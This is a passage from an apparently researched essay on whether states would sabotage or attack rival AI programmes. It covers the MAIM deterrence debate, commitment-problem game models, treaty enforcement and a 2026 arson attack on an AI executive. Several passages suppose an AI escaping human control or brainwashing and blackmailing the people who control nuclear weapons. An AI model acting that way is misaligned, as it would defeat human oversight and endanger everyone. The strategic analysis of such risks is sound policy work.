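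Scher and colleagues plainly worried that a government could use Article XII as a pretext, so they forbid conquest and regime change and require a public statement. But the attacker judges the evidence for itself, and the Council reviews the attack only afterward. If the Council decides these reviews by consensus, as it does when approving inspections, America and China could each block a ruling against itself. One of the paper's own precedents, the American bombing of Iraq in 1998, is discouraging. The United States bombed Iraq to reduce its capacity to make weapons of mass destruction, then invaded five years later and overthrew the government over stockpiles that did not exist.

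The second premise, that a ban needs enforcement, may not hold for every country. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose to race or pause, and assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe for both. Depending on how much the states fear catastrophe, how far apart they are and how much the winner gains, there are four possible results:

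- Both pause because racing is not worth the risk.
- Both race because each fears the other's victory more than the catastrophe.
- Both would prefer to pause, but only if each trusts the other to do the same.
- The leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

The paper is a preprint without peer review, and one of its authors, Anthony Aguirre, runs the Future of Life Institute.

A simplified version shows how much the decision to race depends on fear of catastrophe. In the most tempting case, the rival has paused, and a state is sure to lose if it doesn't race and sure to win if it does, unless there is a catastrophe. A win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and a catastrophe as −*C*. With a 15% chance of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, which is positive until *C* reaches about 5.7. A government would therefore pause without being threatened if it thought extinction was six times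 as bad as victory was good. Most people would consider extinction far worse than that.

The threat of force matters mainly for governments that do not believe the danger is real. Scher and colleagues write that deterrence must work on those who wrongly think superintelligence would benefit them. But such a government would see two nuclear powers, both well ahead in AI, threatening to bomb anyone who tries to catch up. It would have good reason to suspect that the stated danger was a pretext, and perhaps to hide its data centres or put air defences around them.

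Scher and colleagues expect nearly every country to join once America and China have, partly for access to AI infrastructure and partly under pressure. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked afterwards. They admit this may be hard to enforce. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built its bombs despite sanctions, which supports their view that sanctions are not enough. But nobody bombed North Korea to stop it, which counts against them.

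### Attacks by individuals

Federal prosecutors say a 20-year-old Texan threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of an AI company's chief executive on 10 April 2026. Press reports identified the executive as OpenAI's Sam Altman. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the Texan then went to the company's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Prosecutors say police found him with kerosene and a document that called for killing AI executives and investors and asked others to join his movement.

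The authorities allege that the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home had the same motive de Garis gave his Terrans. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) cites court filings in which the accused warned of "impending extinction". Nobody was hurt. The state charged him with trying to murder Altman and a security guard, and he pleaded not guilty in May. In WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026), his lawyer says that he was having a mental health crisis, did not want to harm anyone and had publicly argued for peaceful measures against AI. ABC7's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing in July. No court had yet decided whether the allegations were true.

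The organised opponents of superintelligence condemned the attack. Aguirre said that violence and intimidation had no place in the AI debate. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, said the accused had no role in the group. He had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None openly called for violence, though the group had flagged one as "ambiguous". If the allegations are true, an occasional visitor to the forum became violent, but the movement remained peaceful.

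Yudkowsky wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* after the attack. Some of his critics argue that anyone who really believed AI would kill everyone would have to approve of killing its makers. He replies that killing them would not work. A company that lost an executive would appoint another, and if a company collapsed, its rivals would buy its chips. Blocking a coal-fired power station does a little good by itself, he argues, because slightly less carbon dioxide enters the air. But shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of humanity, because in his view everyone would still die, slightly later.

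He also distinguishes legal force from vigilante violence. People can learn what the law forbids and avoid punishment by obeying it, but they cannot know what will set off a stranger with a petrol bomb. He wants Altman to have nothing to fear except laws that apply to everyone. Scher and colleagues likewise treat researchers as people to regulate, interview and, if necessary, prosecute. In a footnote, they suggest that states might consider making it a crime against humanity to deliberately try to build superintelligence at everyone else's expense.

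The distinction is sound within a country that has decent courts, but less clear for an air strike. A government can avoid a strike by obeying the treaty, but the technicians on the night shift may know nothing about the dispute. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that states can be lawless and that others sometimes defend the law against them, as Parliament did against Charles I.

Yudkowsky's claim that violence achieves nothing also has a gap, because his own side wants time to solve the problem of controlling AI and so cannot treat delay as worthless. Several readers of the essay suggested that an attacker might hope to gain time or to frighten others out of the industry. Yudkowsky argues more convincingly that his plan needs the public and at least two governments to agree with him, and that violence loses sympathy for the side that commits it.

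The evidence for this is decent but not conclusive. Yudkowsky says that statistics show nonviolent movements succeed more often, especially in countries with functioning police. Another reader, who had reviewed the research on protests, was 90 per cent confident that peaceful protest works and 80 per cent confident that violent protest does not, but only 40 per cent confident that violence backfires. A critic replied that successful violent groups tend to conceal or justify what they did, and that scholars are reluctant to publish findings in favour of violence. For opponents of AI, the political case against violence seems clearer than the statistical one, because a government that has to guard AI executives from assassins will find it harder to be seen giving the assassins what they want.

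### Whether a violent faction is forming

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

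Roussel and colleagues report a poll by the same institute in which 64 per cent of Americans thought that superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for a ban and so has an interest in the result, but they say that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports it. They also cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction.

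Neither figure measures willingness to fight. The 64 per cent agreed to a condition on developing a technology, much as they might for a new drug, and many may have been thinking of jobs or fraud. Some people oppose data centres because they raise electricity prices. Somebody who sabotaged one for that reason would be a criminal with a local grievance and no motive to attack one in another country.

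Violent groups usually come from the edges of large movements. The Weather Underground grew out of Students for a Democratic Society in 1969, when some of that organisation's leaders lost patience with peaceful protest against the Vietnam War. It had a few hundred members at most, compared with tens of thousands in the parent organisation. The group planted bombs in the Capitol and the Pentagon, but the war continued until governments ended it.

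The opponents of superintelligence could produce a group like that. They believe the stakes could not be higher and that time is short, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to act. If AI keeps improving and governments keep refusing, more people may conclude that peaceful methods have failed. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay has already argued that nobody should expect or hope that sane people will refrain from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone. A violent faction would need that kind of justification. But a comment on a website does not show that an organisation exists, and prosecutors named no accomplices in their account of the San Francisco attack. The leaders whose approval such a group would most want have told people not to use violence.

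Even a determined group could not fight de Garis's war without a state's armed forces. To stop superintelligence, it would have to destroy well-guarded data centres in several countries before their owners could move the work elsewhere, and then prevent anyone from rebuilding for decades.

Today's opponents of superintelligence write treaties and lobby politicians. If they persuade governments, they will have those governments' armed forces behind them without a coup. The United States and China would then hold the power to strike, most likely at targets in other countries.

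## The case that a state would attack a rival's AI programme

A state may fear a rival's superintelligence even if the rival fully controls it, but fear alone doesn't explain a war. Wars are expensive, and two governments that can foresee how one would end could agree to that outcome and avoid the expense. For example, if China feared American domination, the two countries could agree in advance how much independence China would keep. The best argument that a state would attack anyway is that nobody could enforce such an agreement.

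### Why a settlement might not hold

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, asked why sensible leaders would ever fight when a deal could leave both sides better off. Suppose two states are quarrelling over territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever won. Each therefore expects 30 from a war, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 30.

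One of his answers is that they may disagree about who would win, since each side keeps secrets about its own forces and has reason to bluff. Another is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when neither side has secrets. A state that is growing stronger can offer generous terms today, but it can demand new ones once it is strong, and no court or police force will hold it to the old ones. The weakening state can foresee this, so it may prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning.

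*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces several apparently different causes of war to this difficulty. The shift in power has to be large and fast to lead to war. If it is slow, the rising state can make small concessions every year, so the other side never has a good year to attack. If it is sudden, the rising state would have to make all its concessions in advance, and it may not have enough to give. In 1914 German generals believed that Russia's army would be too strong for them by about 1917, and some wanted war before then.

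A bid for superintelligence would be an extreme case, because the shift in power could be nearly total and, if AI systems took over AI research, could happen within months. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would reassure Russia. Russia would have reason to worry even if the promise were sincere, because a later president could break it and nobody would be strong enough to stop them.

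### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the argument works and where it fails. Two states dispute a prize that yields 1 unit of income a year to whoever controls it. Both value income a year from now at 0.9 of income today, so permanent control is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. If the declining state fights now, it has a 0.5 chance of winning and keeping the whole prize, and the war costs it *c* either way. War now is therefore worth 5 − *c* to it.

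Next year the rising state will have superintelligence, and the declining state would then lose almost any war. It would have no threat to bargain with, so its position would be worth about 0. Before then, the rising state can offer at most all of this year's income, which is 1. If *c* is 2, war is worth 3 to the declining state and peace is worth 1, so it attacks.

A binding promise would prevent this war. If the rising state could commit to paying 0.4 a year forever, the declining state would get 4 instead of 3. The rising state would keep 6, and it can expect no more than 5 from a war. But by next year the rising state would have no reason to pay.

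Real governments won't know whether the shift is coming. Let *q* be the chance that it comes next year. If it doesn't come, the declining state can still threaten a war worth 3, so its rival must offer terms worth 3 and has no reason to offer more. Those terms are worth 2.7 after discounting by a year. Peace is then worth 1 + 2.7(1 − *q*), so war is better for the declining state if *q* is above 0.7/2.7, or about 26 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other costs.

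| Cost of war (*c*) | Value of war now (5 − *c*) | War pays if the chance of the shift is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 17% |
| 2 | 3 | 26% |
| 3 | 2 | 44% |
| 4 or more | 1 or less | never |

War is never worthwhile at a cost of 4 or more, because the rising state can always hand over one year's income, which is worth at least as much as war.

A government can therefore have reason to attack even when it thinks the danger will probably not happen. At a cost of 2, a government that put the chance at 27 per cent would go to war. If its estimates were accurate, nearly three-quarters of the wars it started at that level of suspicion would be fought to prevent a shift that was not about to happen.

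A faster shift strengthens the incentive for war. If the shift takes a month instead of a year, the rising state has only a month's income, about 0.09, to hand over before the shift is complete. If the shift is certain to happen, war is then worthwhile at any cost up to about 4.9.

The example also relies on assumptions that favour attacking. It gives the declining state an even chance of winning everything for good, but an attack on data centres might only delay the rival. If the rival rebuilt in two years, the attacker would face the same choice again. The example also assumes that the declining state's later position is worthless. If a surviving nuclear arsenal kept the value of that position above about 2.2, the state would not attack at a cost of 2, even if it were certain the shift was coming.

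The expected harm to the attacker matters most, and between nuclear powers it depends largely on the risk of nuclear war. Suppose an attack does the attacker 1 unit of harm in itself and a nuclear war would do a further 100. A 3 per cent chance of nuclear war then raises the expected harm to 4, which is enough to make the attack not worthwhile. The case for quiet sabotage is therefore much stronger than the case for an air raid, as long as the sabotage works and the victim does not respond with something worse.

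### What Mutual Assured AI Malfunction adds

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make claims that closely fit this example, though they do not present a formal model. They think that automated research could quickly produce superintelligence, that a monopoly on it would give its owner almost total power, and that rivals can easily interfere.

A state could begin acting against a rival's AI programme with the mildest step, espionage, at first only to learn what the rival is doing. It could then move up to covert sabotage of AI training, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this an escalation ladder. Starting low gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether the milder methods work. A government that would never risk an air raid might well accept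 the risk of the lower steps.

A defender of the scheme, commenting on a critical essay, said that stealing a model is arguably also a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. A state that can run the model it stole has less reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing from them. Such a country would have the least to lose from ending the race by force, and Russia has thousands of nuclear warheads.

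As well as making a recommendation, *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will sabotage any rival that comes close to dominance, whether or not anybody adopts a doctrine about it. It said in 2025 that the world was already approaching this condition. In support, Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to hide easily underground, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They add that spies and military hackers need little excuse to prepare attacks on a rival's technology, because that is their job. This is a persuasive reason to expect preparation, but not necessarily an attack, since armed forces prepare for many attacks that they never make.

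The recommendation is that governments make this situation more orderly by telling each other which projects they would attack and how far they would go, putting data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, not fortifying them in ways that look like preparation for a breakout, and agreeing on inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this arrangement to be temporary. They want it to hold off a dangerous bid for some years, until states can build something easier to verify.

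A government could accept the prediction that a rival would attack its AI programme but reject the recommendation to leave the programme exposed so that an attack would be more orderly. People who expect an attack usually try to protect themselves from it.

### How racing invites an attack

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI before anyone else. The following month *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argued that the reasons for such a race are also reasons against it.

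Advocates of a race to superintelligence assume that the winner will have a decisive military advantage, which must include a way to overcome the loser's nuclear deterrent. They also assume that governments are rational, want above all to survive, and understand what is at stake. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, and conclude that China and Russia will see an American project as a threat to their existence and may risk war to stop it. American AI leaders have given China and Russia some grounds for this view. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left America without an equal.

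They see only a few ways a state could race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but the case for racing assumes that they do. The state might keep the project secret, but the work is probably too large to hide. Or the rivals might think they could win the race themselves. They would then have less reason to attack, but the state would no longer have much assurance of winning, which was the point of racing.

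Katzke and Futerman think a rival might gamble on a limited cyber or conventional attack, though they do not claim it would start a nuclear war. The rival would be hoping that neither side wanted to escalate, so the availability of milder weapons could make an attack more likely. Even if nobody attacks, they argue, the state racing to build advanced AI must still avoid losing control of it, and then remain a democracy once a few people command it.

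They conclude that superintelligence creates a "trust dilemma". Each state would prefer that both hold back, and races only because it expects the other to race. The Terrans and Cosmists faced the same problem in the earlier payoff table. If each side can check that the other is holding back, neither has a reason to race.

Philip Root's RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), starts with a more pessimistic game, a Prisoner's Dilemma that the United States and China play once. The Terrans' and Cosmists' table becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma if the reward for striking an opponent who holds back rises from 6 to 12. Each side then does better by striking, whether the other holds back (12 instead of 10) or strikes (2 instead of 0). Both therefore strike and get 2, when they could have had 10 by holding back. In Root's version, economic growth is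 highest if both states cooperate, but each sabotages the other. Trust would not help, because a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would still do better by sabotage.

Root then adds complications and finds that each makes the competition fiercer and less stable. In one model, a breakthrough in AGI brings "wonder weapons" that upset the military balance. In others, the two states meet repeatedly or can strike first.

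The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition usually makes cooperation easier. With the payoffs above, a state that cheats gains 2 once and then loses 8 in every later round if the victim stops cooperating. Wonder weapons may explain the result, because a state that expects to disarm its victim has no later rounds to worry about.

In his last model, Root adds dangers to both players that build up over time, such as misuse of AI, the spread of dangerous systems, and machines that do not act as their makers intended. These could make cooperation worthwhile, at least on keeping the technology from spreading. Root therefore agrees with Katzke and Futerman more than their opening games suggest. If leaders think that winning the race would be safe, they are in something like a Prisoner's Dilemma and sabotage makes sense. If they think the winner might lose control of its own machine,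 mutual restraint becomes the best result for both, and inspections can help. We cannot learn from either paper which of these views the leaders of China and the United States hold.

Katzke and Futerman may be too hopeful about inspections. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and to have few links with the rest of the economy, as was true of weapons that states have successfully controlled. But the leading companies now sell access to much the same kinds of model they use for their own research, and a data centre that serves customers by day could train a new system at night.

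### Where the line would be

A government that threatens to attack has to decide what would trigger the attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that the trigger be the start of an intelligence explosion, when a large fleet of AI systems does AI research without human help. Hendrycks has said the explosion would probably take months, and that rivals could detect and disrupt it.

David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), replies that a line at automated research is about as late as a line could be, because such research might lead to a decisive weapon before a foreign government understood what was happening. Automated research also has no clear starting point. Suppose AI systems do 30 per cent of a company's research this year, 60 per cent next year and 90 per cent the year after. A rival that tolerated 60 per cent will find it hard to justify a war over 70. Abecassis argues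 that moving the line back to the abilities that make automated research possible does not solve this, because those abilities arrive with ordinary progress. A model that is better at programming is probably also better at helping to build its successor, and its makers can improve it further after training in ways they did not foresee.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney make a similar comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but they say AI development has no equivalent event.

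Hendrycks and Khoja think critics ask for too much precision about what would trigger an attack. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Laws use vague words such as "reasonable" and people still obey them. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat to attack over something as vague as "AGI" would be useless, but they think states could start with a rough line and clarify it in talks. If talks failed, a state could use a small act of sabotage to show the rival that it had gone too far.

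Deterrence can work despite some vagueness, but these examples are easier to judge than automated research. Everybody notices a power cut, and a court eventually decides what was reasonable. Two governments arguing over whether a company's research is mostly automated would have neither an obvious event nor a judge. A government that uses sabotage as a message also assumes that the victim will connect it with the right offence and will not mistake it for the start of a larger attack.

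Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which foreign governments could see more easily. But this would restrict a great deal of harmless and useful AI, and a state would have to threaten force over a building long before anybody could show that it was dangerous. His institute later wrote limits of this kind into its draft treaty.

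### What a rival could see

Even a clear line is of little use to a government that can't tell when its rival has crossed it. The AI Frontiers essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), which Hendrycks and Khoja attribute to Jason Ross Arnold, gives several reasons to expect mistakes. Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms. DeepSeek-R1, which surprised American policymakers in January 2025, needed much less infrastructure than comparable American systems. Research takes place in many laboratories, often at several sites, and progress after a breakthrough might outpace intelligence reports.

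Arnold describes two mistakes American officials might make. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, they might mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence and attack. They might also fail to notice a new kind of model and do nothing until it was too late. He also worries that each side will fear an attack based on the other's mistakes and strike first.

Espionage can make these fears worse. A spy who learns how far a rival has got may also steal its methods, so the rival will probably treat the spying as part of the race. A state can also plant false information to seem further behind than it is.

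*Superintelligence Strategy* offers inspections as the remedy and suggests that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept them. Abecassis at MIRI finds this circular, because a government needs inspections to know when its rival has crossed the line but gets them only by threatening to punish a crossing it cannot yet see. He thinks the way out would be to threaten something other than the secret project, such as ordinary AI services or targets unrelated to AI, but he recognises that states would resist such blackmail.

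Hendrycks and Khoja reply that bad information would cause trouble in any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposals. They are right, and this supports their prediction that a state would attack. In the worked example a government attacks over a chance of about one in four, so it does not need good intelligence to go to war. But the point gives less support to their claim that the arrangement would be stable. If states follow the advice and announce that they will attack when the danger is near, they will still have to guess when that is, and they will have publicly committed themselves to acting on the guess.

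Poor information can also lead to inaction, because officials who receive conflicting reports may wait for more evidence. Wildeford and Delaney note that before risking a war, leaders would have to be highly confident both that superintelligence could give a rival decisive power and that the rival was about to get it.

### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Within days of the original paper, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), three researchers at RAND, published the first detailed criticism of it, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argue, among other things, that the threat may give its target no reason to stop. If losing its programme is the only penalty, a state does better to carry on, because it would then lose the programme only if somebody attacked and the attack succeeded, whereas stopping makes the loss certain.

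Hendrycks and Khoja answer that their scheme can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The state would have to spend money and time protecting its project, which would slow it down. It might also choose safer research methods if those were less likely to provoke an attack. If it ignored repeated warnings, everyone would learn something about its intentions. These are real benefits, but the result would still be a race, only slower and with more sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would continue regardless of the response they describe.

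Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than cause delay. He has taken part in exercises in which players representing America and China secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides usually kept advancing, but more slowly, and he had not yet seen even open attacks stop the work. He admits that the sample is small, and players in a game do not risk the destruction of real cities. Still, if sabotage only delays a state that hopes to dominate the world, an attacker who wants to deter it must threaten other things it values. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, and it carries a greater danger of general war than deterrence by denial, which works by convincing an opponent that its plan will fail.

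The attacker may also be the one that backs down. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore prefer the risk of American domination later to the risk of nuclear war now. Hendrycks and Khoja use essentially the same American threat to show that vague warnings can deter. If the threat does protect the power grid, and the American government regards its largest data centres as equally important, it should protect them too.

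In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, one of the three RAND critics, argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also warns that whichever side reached superintelligence first might be able to block the attack meant to stop it. The attacker would then have to move early, on weak evidence. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues had earlier feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

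Not all of these objections make an attack less likely. China's leaders will probably not attack if they believe that an attack would fail or bring ruin, but they have a reason to attack soon if they believe that it would work this year and fail next year.

Governments have shown little sign so far of thinking like this. In April 2025 Abecassis asked why, if states were so ready to sabotage each other's AI, nobody could point to threats or sabotage beyond export controls on chips. Mazarr likewise finds that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting a long, gradual competition in which using AI throughout the economy matters as much as having the best model. Hendrycks and Khoja can reply that nobody has yet come close enough to superintelligence to provoke an attack, and that successful sabotage might look like an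 ordinary technical failure. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the prediction hard to test before the crisis it describes happens.

### Whether to make AI programmes easier or harder to attack

Mazarr objects that Hendrycks and his co-authors misunderstand why nuclear deterrence worked. In the Cold War it rested on second-strike capability, he argues, whereas under their scheme peace depends on both sides being able and willing to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison with nuclear deterrence was meant only to help explain the idea, and that sabotage can deter without retaliation, or even without the victim knowing who was responsible.

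Mazarr proposes that America and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Because neither would fully trust the promise, he also wants America to disperse, conceal and defend its data centres, and to keep up in AI so that it never becomes desperate. His former co-author Karl Mueller has moved in the same direction. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend a more resilient AI industry and defences against new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

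Hendrycks and Khoja regard a hidden and heavily fortified race as the most dangerous outcome, because each side would imagine the worst about the other. Mazarr is less worried because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single step gives anyone complete control. If he is right, power will shift too slowly for the commitment problem to cause a war. But if he is wrong, a state on the edge of defeat would have little reason to keep the promises of restraint he proposes, even though that is when they would be most needed.

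Fortification can also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. A rival has little reason to attack a programme it cannot damage, but dispersing or burying data centres takes years. During that time, the rival can see that its chance of a successful attack is shrinking and will be gone once the work is finished. A government that already fears what the programme will produce may see the start of construction as the last good time to strike.

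## The case that such a war is unlikely or avoidable

A government that thinks it is about to lose its last good chance to attack will start a war only if it also expects the rival's AI to cause a large, lasting shift in the balance of power and expects the rival to abuse its new strength. It must also think that an attack would work and would not lead to something worse. Sceptics doubt that any government will believe all of this at once.

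### What a government would have to believe

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), by two researchers at RAND, examines these conditions in three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes the variables from another version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The odds of war depend on what shift in power leaders expect, how well the available attacks would work, what the attacker would lose by using them, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway.

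Whether rivals would go to war to prevent a shift in power depends on how large, fast and lasting they expect it to be. If AI only made the leader's economy grow a little faster, its rivals could tolerate that, as America has tolerated decades of faster growth in China. They could also tolerate a slow shift, with new systems taking years to spread through factories and armies. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived, in which case there would be little to fight over.

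An attack's chance of success and its risks depend on the method. Hackers might spoil a training run cheaply but delay the rival by only a few weeks. Missiles would do more damage, but firing them at America or China would mean attacking a nuclear power.

A government also has alternatives to attack. Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, suggests in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that China might be content to let America reach AGI first, then steal what it could and use the technology better. If so, an attack on American laboratories would destroy the research that China meant to copy.

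Expectations of later conflict matter because a shift in power frightens only those who expect to suffer from it. Britain did not fight to stop the United States from overtaking it in the early twentieth century, partly because few people in London thought America would use its strength to destroy Britain.

According to the passages Clark quotes, the risk of attack is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect this to happen quickly and the first country to keep its lead. Such leaders might risk using force if they thought they could avoid a general war, which would ruin them as surely as falling behind would.

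The items on this long list are not independent. Suppose there is an even chance that a leader will hold each of four beliefs: that the shift will be large, that it will be fast, that it will last, and that force could stop it. If the beliefs were unrelated, the chance of holding all four would be 1 in 16. But a leader who is convinced that AI will soon improve itself explosively will probably expect the shift to be large, fast and lasting. If those three beliefs tend to come together, the chance of holding all four is closer to 1 in 4.

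Clark calls such leaders "AGI-pilled" and sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely, but if advisers keep quiet, Rendall and colleagues would add, leaders will also underestimate the danger of losing control of it.

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is relatively more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This makes the winner of the race the likelier attacker, whereas most writers on the subject worry about a desperate state that has fallen behind. The finding is plausible because the winner's leaders would have seen what AGI can do and might have better weapons than their victim. If America won, the greater risk would be an American attack on Chinese data centres.

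Burdette and Mueller reached much the same conclusion in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, a July 2025 article they wrote with Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In his chapter, Mueller explains why a list of possible causes does not make war probable. AI would first have to give leaders a motive to use force, such as insecurity, overconfidence or confusion. Deterrence would then have to fail, with leaders deciding that force was a good idea despite the likely consequences. Governments have such motives far more often than they go to war.

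### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

In a war between America and China, the main consequence to fear is nuclear retaliation. Fearon did much to explain how a shift in power can cause a war, but he does not think AI will produce a large enough shift between nuclear powers. His chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues starts with North Korea, which has a tiny economy, less than half of South Korea's population and about 2 per cent of China's. Before 1945 such a country would have been almost helpless against a great power unless it was allied with another great power. Today no country can safely invade North Korea, because a few missiles that survived the attack could destroy cities.

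America's thousands of extra warheads do not change this, and neither would an economy that AI had made ten times larger. Fearon compares an old-fashioned war between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A nuclear crisis is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country that cares more about the outcome can bid higher.

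AI could overturn this only by enabling a first strike that destroyed all the enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. The table lists the main targets and some of the countermeasures Fearon describes.

| Target | What the attacker would need to do | What the defender could do |
|---|---|---|
| **Submarines** | Find every one at sea and sink them all at about the same time | Station them in inland waters, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of enemy hunters |
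| **Mobile missiles** | Track every launcher and tell it from the fakes | Add decoys |
| **Command systems** | Break in, then destroy the weapons before the defender recovers | Disconnect the systems from outside networks and keep random codes on paper |
| **Warheads in flight** | Intercept nearly all of them | Release decoys, or use missiles that change course unpredictably |

The attacker would have to destroy every target at once. If it had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 targets, independently of the others, its chance of destroying all of them would be only 37 per cent. To raise that to 99 per cent, it would need a 99.99 per cent chance against each one. Nobody can rehearse such an attack on a real enemy, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could estimate the odds reliably. He also cites Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who argues that combining readings from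 so many sensors into one accurate picture may be too hard for any computer.

Hacking could avoid this problem, because exploiting one flaw in a command system might disable every weapon at once. Fearon replies that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender could repair the system.

The cheapest countermeasures are decoys, paper codes and stricter separation from outside networks, since they protect existing weapons. Others would take years. To put missile submarines in Lake Baikal, for example, Russia would have to build them on its shores, because they could not reach the lake from the sea. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defences. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a torpedo or a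 small bomb smuggled into a city. Fearon notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

Fearon admits that these defences would fail against an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. But he objects to assuming that AI could have any power that physics allows. If it could, he says, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on AI everywhere at once, by force if necessary. He means this as a reason to reject the assumption, whereas Yudkowsky accepts something close to the conclusion.

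Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. People could hardly have imagined viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. They suggest that humans speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

The gorilla analogy is a fair warning against certainty, but it doesn't help a president who is considering a first strike. He would need to be confident that almost none of the enemy's nuclear weapons would survive, and if he could not follow the machine's reasoning, he would have to trust its conclusion and risk his own cities. Fearon therefore makes a strong case that a state with superintelligence would hesitate to attack another nuclear power.

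It does less to reassure that other power. If the shift took months, that power would have time to make decoys but not to build submarines. A nuclear arsenal also offers no protection against an AI that has escaped human control, and Fearon says he has no considered view on that danger. Knowing that its own missiles still worked would not stop a state from attacking a project it feared was reckless.

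### Why a mistaken fear might be enough

Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than how fast it is advancing. His example is Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war because they thought their position would otherwise become hopeless. He can imagine Chinese leaders feeling the same way if they were about to lose the race to AGI decisively.

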